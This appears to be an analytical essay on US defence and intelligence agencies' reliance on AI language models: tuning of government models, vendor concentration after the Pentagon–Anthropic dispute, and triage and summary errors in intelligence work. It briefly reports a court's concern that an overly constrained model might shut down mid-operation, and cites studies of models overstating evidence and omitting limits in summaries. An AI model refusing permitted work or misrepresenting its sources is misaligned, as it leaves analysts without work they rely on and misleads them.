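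In the earlier example, the original model gave nine-to-one odds for "exercise" over "attack". Suppose the graders check whether an answer cites its sources, follows the agency's format and avoids needless refusals. Two answers that do equally well on these checks get the same reward, whichever conclusion they reach. The exponent is then zero, so the tuned model gives the same odds. The odds change only if the graders reward one conclusion over the other, which requires them to know something about this army, or armies like it, that the model got wrong.

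Real training only approximates this formula, and it can change the model's answers on subjects the training didn't cover. It can also add mistakes. If graders slightly prefer warnings because a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, the exponent becomes negative. A reward advantage of 2.2*β* for "attack" would bring odds of nine to one against an attack down to about even. Every agency using the tuned version would then share a tendency towards alarm that the public model doesn't have.

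Further training on a lot of new text could change more, particularly for the languages Anthropic mentions. If the public model was trained on almost no text in a border dialect, the new text might fill some gaps in its factual knowledge as well as improve its grasp of the dialect. So Claude Gov probably makes fewer mistakes than ordinary Claude on the material Anthropic chose to improve, and much the same mistakes elsewhere.

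### What developers have made public about testing

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, which reports how the model did in their tests. Anthropic states that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but its announcement includes no results and refers to no system card. The card for an ordinary Claude model can't be used instead, because if Claude Gov does refuse less, it must score differently on at least some tests of refusal. Safety tests also mostly check for dangerous behaviour, so a model can pass them all and still misjudge a foreign army.

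Anthropic is more specific about what it hasn't tested. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), it told the court that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It had an obvious interest in making that point, but a developer can hardly vouch for a use it has never tested. OpenAI's announcements promise robustness and reliability, also without figures.

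Official checks serve other purposes. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government are accredited at Impact Level 5, which concerns the protection of data. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions voluntary testing run by the NSA under a presidential order on cybersecurity. Cloud providers and the Defense Department test each new Claude model with prompts that resemble real work, which is closer to what an analyst needs.

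A White House procurement rule could reveal more about the adaptations. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), a vendor that didn't develop the model may have to disclose the controls it has added, including system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. An integrator such as Palantir would seem to fit that description. The rule doesn't bind national security systems, but it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

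A fairly simple experiment would show how much of the base model remains after tuning. Testers could give Claude Gov and the matching public Claude the same documents and ask both 200 questions about past military build-ups whose outcomes are known but came too late for the training data. Suppose each gets 40 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both fail on about eight questions (a fifth of a fifth of 200). Some questions are hard for any model, so the testers should also include a model from another developer. If that model shares 18 mistakes with public Claude while Claude Gov shares 35, the tuning has left most of the base model's mistakes in place. If Claude Gov also shares only about 18, the tuning has reduced the overlap to that of another developer's model, and the argument from the formula is wrong for Claude Gov.

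Old newspapers and published satellite images would be enough for this experiment, so it doesn't require secret documents. But the public can't get Claude Gov, so Anthropic or one of its government customers would have to run the experiment.

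## How many different models the agencies depend on

If a government version of a model keeps most of the original's mistakes, analysts who want a second opinion with different mistakes need a model from another developer. Eight companies have agreed to supply the Defense Department's classified networks, but a company can sign long before officials approve its model, an approved model may never reach the software analysts work in, and analysts may ignore a model that does. Whether their analyses share mistakes depends on which models they use, and that is much harder to find out than which companies have signed.

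### Counting vendors by use

Economists have a standard way to measure whether a few firms dominate a market, and it works for models too. Let *sᵢ* be vendor *i*'s share of all the requests that analysts make, so that the shares add up to one. The effective number of vendors is

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If three vendors have equal shares, *N* is 3. If their shares are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the squares add up to 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and *N* is about 1.5. Small vendors add very little to *N*. With eight vendors, one at 93 per cent and the other seven at 1 per cent each, *N* is only about 1.2.

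The sum of the squared vendor shares is the chance that two requests picked at random went to the same vendor. With shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, there is a 66 per cent chance that two randomly chosen analysts comparing answers both used the same vendor's model.

A single figure for the whole government can mislead, though. Suppose CIA analysts use only Claude, DIA analysts use only a GPT model, and the two agencies make equally many requests. *N* is 2. It is also 2 if analysts at both agencies split their requests evenly between the two models. With one model per agency, a CIA analyst and a DIA analyst never share a vendor, while two colleagues at the same agency always do. With an even split, any two analysts share a vendor half the time. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two agencies' shares, the chance that an analyst at one and an analyst at the other share a vendor is

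$$\sum_i a_i b_i.$$

This overlap is 0 when each agency uses its own model and 0.5 with the even split. It is the better measure of whether one agency can check another.

*N* also depends on the period it covers. An agency that uses Claude through June and a GPT model from July has an *N* of about 2 for the year, although it used only one at a time. Both formulas also treat rival vendors' models as entirely separate, so they overstate diversity if those models tend to make similar errors.

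### From one model to eight companies

The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). For more than a year after that, *N* for frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks was probably close to 1. Other models were approved, but a model that few people use barely raises *N*. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models had secret and top-secret authorisation by early 2025, and Los Alamos was running o3, so Fortune's March 2026 statement that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings is not literally true. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* makes the narrower and more believable claim that Anthropic was the only one of the department's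 four main AI partners with models in its classified workflows.

The four partners were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which each won a contract worth up to $200 million in summer 2025. That December the department opened GenAI.mil for unclassified work. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that the site had over 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. If that means 50 million, the average user sent about 38 prompts, or fewer than two a week, so most users probably used the site lightly. Gemini seems to have been the site's only model until ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August 2026.

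At the start of 2026, the department had contracts with four vendors, but users on classified networks generally had Claude and users on GenAI.mil had Gemini. If the two groups had made the same number of requests, *N* would have been 2, even though many users had no second model to compare with the first.

In February the Defense Department broke with Anthropic over how it could use Claude. The department wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Axios reported. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to phase out Claude, and a few days later he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

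Fortune quoted Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael recalling a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised that they might depend on one software provider with no alternative. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that an official had conceded in mid-February that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

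The department responded with the agreements of 1 May, which cover SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Of these eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, have an established frontier model. Michael counted Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies, and Oracle also mainly rents out computers in this field. Nvidia is best known for chips, though it publishes models too. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released any model by July, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. If one office gets a GPT model from OpenAI and another gets the same model from Microsoft, both offices depend on the same weights.

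Not all the models were ready. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense on the day of the announcement that some companies were still finalising their contracts, and the department gave no dates for when the models would arrive. According to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in early June. By September Michael was saying that users of Palantir's Maven system liked ChatGPT and Grok. He didn't mention Gemini there, so four months after the agreements, his account of Maven is evidence of use for only two of the eight companies' models.

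### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June, President Trump made it official policy for agencies to have a choice of vendors, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors".

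The main worry behind the policy seems to be supply. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes it as a hedge that keeps any one company from becoming a choke point (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). This hedge works even if nobody uses the spare vendors, as long as they can take over, but independent judgement requires analysts to use them now. The memorandum has no target for how agencies should spread their use across vendors, so an agency could have four vendors on contract, send 95 per cent of its requests to one of them, and still comply.

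Other parts of the memorandum could reduce the number of vendors. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Most readers took this rule as a reference to Anthropic. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in the same commentary how the United States gains from losing one of the world's leading AI companies. The country would be worse off on the measure above even if every remaining model were as good as Claude.

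The White House also ordered agencies to start joint "data and model exchanges" that staff can reach from several networks. An exchange could give a small agency like INR the same choice of models as the CIA, but it could also lead everyone to use whichever model it lists first.

Anthropic won its California case against the broader government restrictions in August, but the Washington appeals court's ruling of 25 September lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Every developer trains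 its own models and supplies updates, so on that reasoning the Pentagon would face the same risk if it replaced Claude with one other model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. By then, the department had announced that it no longer used the company's products.

### Taking Claude out of Maven

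That announcement came on 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth set the deadline and more than five weeks after it passed. The delay has more than one explanation, but it is the best public evidence of how much the department depended on Claude.

Maven is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data. According to the BBC, analysts use it to find and organise satellite images and drone footage, and Maven then passes the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials have also often used Maven to write one-page briefs for their superiors, and such a brief could be all a commander reads about the army on the border.

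Accounts of when Claude left Maven conflict, but some use there probably continued past August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use for intelligence analysis in the week before the October announcement and was embedded in Maven. Perhaps Palantir had changed the default model while some users or workflows stayed with Claude. Michael had an interest in making the move look easy, and some of the BBC's sources were former officials who may not have known the latest details. The department made its announcement in reply to the BBC's questions and didn't explain why it had missed the deadline.

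Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) gives a technical reason for the delay. Palantir had used Claude to build some of Maven's prompts and workflows, so it had to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model.

A hypothetical example shows why simply swapping models can fail. A Maven workflow asks the model to list every military unit in a report. Ordinary software looks up the names in a database, and the model then writes a brief on the units the software found. Engineers have adjusted the prompt until Claude writes each name as it appears in the database, such as "3 TB". The new model writes "3rd Tank Brigade", so the software finds no match and the brief omits the brigade without any error message. Someone has to check every workflow for faults like this, and in the real switch from Claude they had to do it during a war,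 because the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set his deadline.

Analysts also had to replace their habits. Someone who has used Claude for a year may have learned that it handles tables badly or overstates the importance of troop movements, so she knows what to check. With a new model she has to learn the weaknesses again, and for the first few months she will probably trust it too much on some tasks and too little on others.

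Reluctance may explain part of the delay. A former senior defence official told the BBC that there was concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools, and some users may have hoped that the courts would overturn the ban. The technical work alone may therefore have needed less than seven months. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed that these systems are "not just plug and play". This seems right, but the dependence was not permanent, since the department replaced its main classified model during a war.

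Replacing Claude doesn't by itself raise *N*. If nearly everyone on Maven moved from Claude to ChatGPT, *N* stayed at about 1. Michael said that users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, and that each model had its strengths "depending on the mission". Using several models this way could still leave each kind of task with only one, for example if analysts use Grok for quick searches and ChatGPT for drafting. Detecting this would require measuring each model's share of use task by task.

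Kahn told DefenseScoop that another benefit of having several models is that users could compare answers directly and learn that the systems don't all work the same way. An analyst who gets "attack" from ChatGPT and "exercise" from Grok has a good reason to go back to the reports. But analysts only get that benefit if they ask both models, and a busy analyst with a satisfactory first answer often won't.

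The software around the models has meanwhile become more concentrated. According to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026), the Pentagon reportedly made Palantir's Maven a "program of record" in March, which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt. As more offices adopt it, more analysts will use the same company's software, whichever model they choose.

### What the intelligence agencies use

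The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but by April 2026 it was using Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model known for finding software weaknesses, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). In May, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the government and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract to preserve this access. The contract left out the "any lawful use" wording that had caused the dispute, and it was to keep the model away from Americans' data. About six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026).

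Then the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, which forced the company to pull back its most advanced models. Defense One (2026) reported that this could disrupt some of the NSA's work. A Pentagon ban and then an export rule had now threatened the agency's access to one company's models, and neither had anything to do with how well the models worked. It's easy to see why Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that his agency wanted access to all the models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

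It isn't clear whether the NSA still uses Mythos. The department's October statement, which MeriTalk also received, covers "Anthropic products" without exceptions. But NSPM-11 allows exceptions, and when Michael was asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he said "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker. He also ruled out supply-chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refuses, but he didn't rule out all use.

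Mythos may also matter less to intelligence analysis than the attention it gets suggests, because searching software for weaknesses is a different job from weighing an intercept against a photograph. Defense One (2026) reported in September that an NSA official expected analysts to use AI tools for the second kind of work "in the near future", to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster. Even if the agency had the widest choice of models in the government, few of its analysts might use any of them to form judgements.

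At the CIA, analysts can choose from the repository of approved models, and the agency plans to add AI "co-workers" to its analytics platform. Michael Ellis, its deputy director, said in April that these would help with basic tasks such as drafting and editing and would not "do the thinking for our analyst", ExecutiveBiz reported. If the platform has one default model, analysts could end up using it more than the others in the repository, because they would have to leave their usual software to use another. Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. That number doesn't help much in estimating *N*, since 300 projects can all run on one model.

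The CIA also built Osiris, a generative AI platform that ExecutiveBiz reports is in use across all eighteen intelligence organisations. It summarises open-source intelligence, which is material from public sources such as news and social media. The CIA may have built the platform around another developer's model, and "in use across" the agencies could mean only a few people at some of them. But if Osiris runs on one model and most analysts rely on it, the overlap between any two agencies is close to 1 for open-source summaries, even if they use different models for secret work. An error in a summary of local news about the army's autumn exercise would then reach analysts at the CIA, DIA and INR.

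DIA has a language model called ChatDIA on JWICS. ExecutiveBiz doesn't identify who developed the model, and the name ChatDIA isn't evidence that DIA trained it. If ChatDIA ran on Claude, DIA presumably had to replace the model in 2026.

The CIA is outside the Defense Department, so the Pentagon designation doesn't bind it directly, and the California court ruled against the wider restrictions. The CIA may therefore still be using Claude while DIA can't. If both agencies used only Claude in 2025, their overlap was 1. If DIA then moved entirely to a GPT model while the CIA split its requests evenly between Claude and GPT, the overlap would fall to 0.5. These shares are guesses, but the ban could have made the two agencies' tools less alike, even though it removed a vendor from one of them and that wasn't its purpose.

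### Allies

American officials are often somewhat reassured when an ally reaches the same conclusion. Some allies now use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, according to the BBC, and NATO announced in 2025 that it had bought its own version from Palantir. If an allied headquarters and the Pentagon both ask Maven about the massed army, they may agree partly because they used the same model and workflow.

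An ally with its own classified cloud has more control, but the cloud may still run the same models that American agencies use. Australia's planned top-secret cloud comes from AWS, which could offer Australian analysts many of the models it offers American ones. Axios reported that British agencies have had access to Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute, so British analysts might keep an Anthropic model that most of the Pentagon has lost. Agreement between their analysis and DIA's would then be somewhat more informative than it was when the Pentagon relied on Claude.

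### The missing shares

There is no public data on how much any of these agencies uses each model. The War Department counts people, prompts and agents on GenAI.mil but doesn't break the counts down by model, and that site handles only unclassified work. Warren asked Hegseth how the department chooses a model for a task and how it compares the accuracy of different vendors' models, but even full answers wouldn't show how often analysts use each one.

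Official vendor lists can miss some use of AI models. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports on a WIRED investigation into a contractor who allegedly connected a personal Claude account to an unclassified Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. The connection reportedly lasted about two months. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If the allegations are true, Claude was used on a system where no vendor list would have shown it.

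Invented shares can at least show what range is plausible for the Pentagon's classified networks.

| Shares of use | Effective number of vendors | Chance that two random requests went to the same vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 95%, GPT 5% | 1.1 | 91% |
| GPT 80%, Grok 10%, Claude 10% | 1.5 | 66% |
| GPT 45%, Grok 45%, Claude 10% | 2.4 | 42% |
| GPT 40%, Grok 30%, Gemini 20%, one other 10% | 3.3 | 30% |
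| Eight vendors with equal shares | 8 | 13% |

The top row is a reasonable guess for late 2025. The next two rows fit Michael's September remarks if his "about 90%" refers to use, which he didn't specify. The fourth row would require both Gemini and one of the newer suppliers to gain regular users. No public evidence suggests that the department is near the last row.

The government has a fair reason to keep the shares secret, because an adversary who knew that most analysts used one model could concentrate on deceiving that model. But an agency could calculate *N* from the number of requests to each model, without keeping the questions or answers. It could then publish only *N*, or give it to the congressional intelligence committees, without naming any vendor.

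## How models decide which collected material analysts read

Counting requests treats them all as equally important, but a mistake does far more harm in some than in others. If a model drafts a bad paragraph about the army on the border, an analyst can compare it with the reports and correct it. Mistakes in triage, the sorting of collected material by priority, are harder to catch because triage determines what analysts read. If a model puts the call about the fuel trucks 40,000th in a queue, the analyst will never open it and will have no reason to suspect that it exists.

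Officials want models to do much more triage of collected material. David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, hopes AI will let analysts triage far more material, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The AI "co-workers" planned at the CIA would also help with triage, and would flag trends for analysts to review, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

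The amount of material is also growing. Edwards (2026) reports in *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, added more than 200 satellites in two years. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* credits AI with helping the office expand its fleet, so AI is adding to the material as well as sorting it.

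### From the antenna to the short list

Satellites, listening stations and agents around the border might produce a million items in one day. Those items are already a selection, because people chose where to point the satellites and which frequencies to record.

Software then turns speech into text and foreign text into rough English. The ACLU of Florida notes that the NSA uses AI to assist its human linguists, though the public knows little about how. If speech recognition transcribes the border dialect's word for "fuel" as its word for "tea", the next model will sort the call as if it were about tea.

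That next model may be a filter, which scores every incoming item for how likely it is to matter and passes on those above a threshold. The filter runs before an analyst has asked a question, so it depends on what somebody decided in advance was important. Running a frontier model over a million items a day would take a lot of scarce classified computing, so a smaller model probably does the first pass in most systems. In GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, an older article, the NSA's research director Mark Segal described this kind of sorting as one of the agency's most promising applications. He also warned, using face recognition as his example, that algorithms behave unpredictably on data unlike anything in their training. An army preparing for war in a new way would produce such data.

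A search, unlike a filter, starts from an analyst's question. ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026) includes retrieval among the technical building blocks that agency officials discussed. The CIA has also deployed a chatbot and run AI training for thousands of officers, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*. A search can miss a report, as it did with the agent's remark about Friday, but the analyst may find it by asking again in different words. Asking again won't help if the filter rejected the report and the agency indexes only what the filter passed.

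Finally, a model may summarize the remaining reports. The summary can include a report but omit details from it. For example, "Fuel goes forward on Thursday if they repair the bridge" becomes "the army is moving fuel forward", so the analyst no longer sees the day or the condition.

The analyst sees perhaps twenty items and a few paragraphs of summary. Losses compound across the stages that produce them, even when each stage's success rate looks respectable by itself. If software transcribes 95 per cent of the important items correctly, the filter passes 90 per cent of those and the summary mentions 80 per cent of what remains, then 68 per cent of the important items reach her (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.68) and about a third do not.

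### What a filter catches and what it loses

Two numbers describe a filter. Recall is the share of important items that it passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of unimportant items that it passes by mistake:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{important items passed}}{\text{all important items}},\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{\text{unimportant items passed}}{\text{all unimportant items}}.$$

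Of the day's million items, let 100 matter, and let the filter have 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that matter | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Items that don't | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The filter has cut the material analysts read by 99 per cent. About one in 112 of the items it passes is important, compared with one in 10,000 before filtering. It has also rejected ten important items, roughly one in every 99,000 rejects.

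Analysts would find far fewer important items without this filter. Ten analysts who spend a minute on each item can read 4,800 in an eight-hour day. If they picked those at random from the whole million, they would find an average of about 0.5 important items. If they picked from the 10,089 items the filter selects, they would find about 43. The loss of ten important items is a weak objection to triage, because analysts would be unlikely to read those items without the filter.

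Lowering the threshold would raise recall. The *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), a tool for screening papers for a systematic review (a study that gathers all the research on one question), lets users set the threshold and instructs the model to include a paper when in doubt. But a lower threshold helps only if somebody reads the extra items. Suppose the new threshold catches 97 of the 100 important items and lets through 5 per cent of the rest. The list grows to about 50,000, and ten analysts who read 4,800 of them in no particular order find nine important items, down from 43. They would need to start with the highest-scoring items, but then they would read the same 4,800 under either threshold, so lowering it would make no difference until they had time to read more.

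The 90 per cent figure is too high for some models. Systematic reviews are the nearest public equivalent to intelligence triage, because researchers can count the relevant papers that a model rejected. In *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), 46 of 54 sets of model decisions missed more than half of the relevant papers, and the best missed 14 per cent. The models included small, older ones that anyone could download, so frontier models of 2026 should do considerably better. But small models are the cheapest to run over a million items.

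People and keyword lists also miss a lot of relevant material. A list containing "attack" and "missile" misses a call about fuel, while a model might flag the call because fuel matters to an army. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), language models flagged studies that human reviewers had wrongly rejected, evidence the review could otherwise have lost. Human attention also filters material, by a threshold that nobody records. Imagery analysts may spend up to half their time on familiar activity "in locations where everybody is already looking", according to Warrior Maven's *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, a repost of an older Pentagon article.

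The best-known loss of this kind didn't involve a language model. The congressional inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks found that the NSA had intercepted communications in the three days before the attacks that pointed to possible terrorist activity, but didn't translate or distribute them until afterwards. The intercepts were in a queue, and a model that translated everything immediately and moved the alarming calls to the front might have got them to an analyst in time, although they may not have been specific enough to act on.

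There seems to be no public case in which a language model's filter discarded a report that mattered. That isn't very reassuring, because such a loss would be discovered only if somebody searched the rejected material after a failure, and the findings would usually be secret. Inspectors general finished an evaluation of AI in the NSA's signals intelligence in October 2022, but the government had not released even a declassified version when the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, requested records about the agency's AI.

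### Checking the rejects

In August 2026, Executive Gov quoted Tim Kosiba of the NSA as promising that a human would always "double-, triple-check" what the models put out. He was speaking mainly about obeying the law. The promise is a weak safeguard against lost reports, because a person checking the models' output would not see the ten missing items.

The natural remedy is to read some of the rejects. If there are *R* rejects, *M* of them matter and an auditor reads *n* at random, each important reject has a chance of *n/R* of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is approximately

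$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{R}\right)^{M}.$$

This chance is 1 per cent for a sample of 1,000 items and 10 per cent for a sample of 10,000. Raising it to 95 per cent would take a sample of about 256,000, more than a quarter of the material that the filter was supposed to save people from reading.

An auditor who reads 1,000 rejects and finds nothing important has therefore learned very little. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is compatible with nearly 3,000 important items among the rejects, which would put the filter's recall at about 3 per cent.

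Stratified sampling improves the chance of finding mistakes for the same amount of reading. The auditor divides the rejects into groups and reads a larger share of those where mistakes are likely. One such group is the near misses, items that scored just under the threshold. If there are 20,000 near misses and they include six of the ten lost items, reading 5,000 of them gives an 82 per cent chance of finding at least one lost item.

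Checking near misses won't reveal items that the filter wrongly scored very low, such as the call about "tea". The auditor also needs to sample from groups that don't depend on the score, such as language, region or type of sensor. If 4,000 low-scoring rejects are in the border dialect and three lost items are among them, reading 1,000 at random gives a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one. The two samples together have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one lost item, compared with about 6 per cent for 6,000 items picked at random from all the rejects.

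The auditor can also estimate the total loss. If group *h* has *Nₕ* rejects, of which she reads *nₕ* and finds *kₕ* that matter, the estimate is

$$\hat M=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

If she finds two among the near misses and one in the dialect group, her estimate is 2 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 12, fairly close to the true ten. She still needs a small random sample of everything else, because choosing these groups meant guessing where the filter was weak, and an adversary who writes messages to score low will avoid the obvious groups.

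A second model can help an auditor guess which rejected records are worth checking. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four ways of screening 1,131 records, some human and some using language models. All four rejected the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 would have kept 13 of those, and a second look found that two of the 13 deserved a full reading. That is a far better rate than an auditor of intercepts would get from random sampling. But nobody retrieved the full text of the other 196, so we don't know how many more the review missed.

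All of this requires the agency to keep the rejected items and their scores. The *TiAb Review Plugin* records the model, prompt version, selection criteria and time of every run. Without such records, an agency can't tell which items narrowly missed the list.

### When a second agency filters the same material

The CIA and DIA could each filter the same million items, 100 of them relevant, with 90 per cent recall, so each agency would miss ten relevant items. If the two filters' mistakes are unrelated, the agencies will both miss only about one of the same relevant items. If they use the same filter, both will miss the same ten. Real pairs of filters will fall somewhere in between.

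Neither agency could tell from its own statistics whether the filters were independent or identical, since its recall and the length of its list would be the same in both cases. The agencies would have to compare the important items each had found. With independent filters, 81 of the 100 important items appear on both lists, and each list has nine that the other lacks. Ecologists make a similar comparison to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Here the estimate is 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 important items, which is correct. With identical filters, both agencies find the same 90 items and the estimate is 90, so they would wrongly conclude that they had missed nothing.

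AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, quoted a speaker who worried about agencies reaching different conclusions because their models have different weights, and who asked how the agencies would reconcile those conclusions. In triage, at least, disagreement between models is valuable, because checking items that one filter passed and the other rejected is one of the easiest ways to look for mistakes.

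In practice, one agency often filters material for the others. NSA sorts intercepted telephone calls and sends out reports on the ones it thinks are important. If its filter rejects a call about fuel trucks, analysts at the CIA, DIA and INR won't see it, even if their agencies use models from three different developers.

### What summaries leave out

A checker can catch an invented statement in a summary by looking for it in the reports. An omission is harder to catch because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, there are no words in the summary to inspect. Their test changes one fact in the source, such as "Thursday" to "Sunday", but not the summary. A language model then computes how probable the summary is given the changed source. The probability should fall if the summary includes the day and barely change if it doesn't. The test looks promising,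 but someone has to choose which fact to change, and deciding which facts matter is most of the difficulty.

The best measurements of omissions in AI summaries come from hospitals, where doctors can compare a summary with the patient's record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries in which clinicians marked 46 omissions and five invented statements. The gap was smaller in another review it cites, of GPT-4 summaries from emergency departments, where 47 per cent of summaries had omissions and 42 per cent had invented statements.

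Lin and colleagues also trained a small model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes doctors would include in their own summaries. For 25 other stays, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the summary and listed the ten highest-ranked sentences that it had left out. On average, 5.6 of the ten were meaningful omissions according to at least one of two doctors. When GPT-5-mini rated the sentences' importance instead, the average was 3.3, so the model trained on doctors' past choices was better at finding omissions than a general model. The count may be too high, since one doctor's agreement was enough, or too low, since nobody reviewed omitted sentences ranked below the top ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also no longer a leading model.

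A summary can report a finding but omit its limits. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in expert-written ones. Asking the models for accuracy didn't help and, if anything, made the problem worse. The Claude models did much better than most. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier.

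Newer systems still overstate their evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that read many documents and write a report, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts a claim as "smoothed" if the claim is stronger or broader than the evidence behind it. On every set of questions, an automated judge found that at least 22 per cent of each system's main claims were materially smoothed, and for Gemini Deep Research the share was 85 per cent or more. Reading too little may be one cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited and still smoothed less than most of the others.

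Smoothing the wording of an intelligence report could turn "an agent of unknown reliability heard that the troops will go home on Friday" into "the troops are expected to withdraw" and drop the source information that Directive 203 requires. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from Air Force intelligence staff, asks whether anyone can ensure that model-written summaries are reliable.

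Models may also make new information sound familiar. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six current systems whether 40 research questions had already been studied. The questions came from newly accepted papers, so they were still open. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly classified 98 per cent of them as unstudied. Its ordinary answers stated this plainly only 8 per cent of the time, and usually described related work as having already answered most of the question. Across 22 models, the gap between yes-or-no and ordinary answers tended to be larger for more capable models. If this carries over to intelligence, a model might describe the first fuel movement in years as "broadly consistent with earlier reporting", and a busy analyst would move on. Asking the model separately whether the report contains anything new would probably help,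 because when Zyskind had the models check the cited papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of 34 overstatements of what earlier work had covered.

Ranking has a similar weakness. Zyskind mentions earlier work which found that models overrate related documents, and *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines this problem. An overrated item mostly wastes reading time, but twenty near-copies of what the analyst asked about can push the one surprising report off a short list. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* also cites *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, whose title is its finding. If an agency files machine-written summaries beside the original reports, its search software may therefore rank the summaries higher, although they have lost some detail. The size of either effect on intelligence files is unknown.

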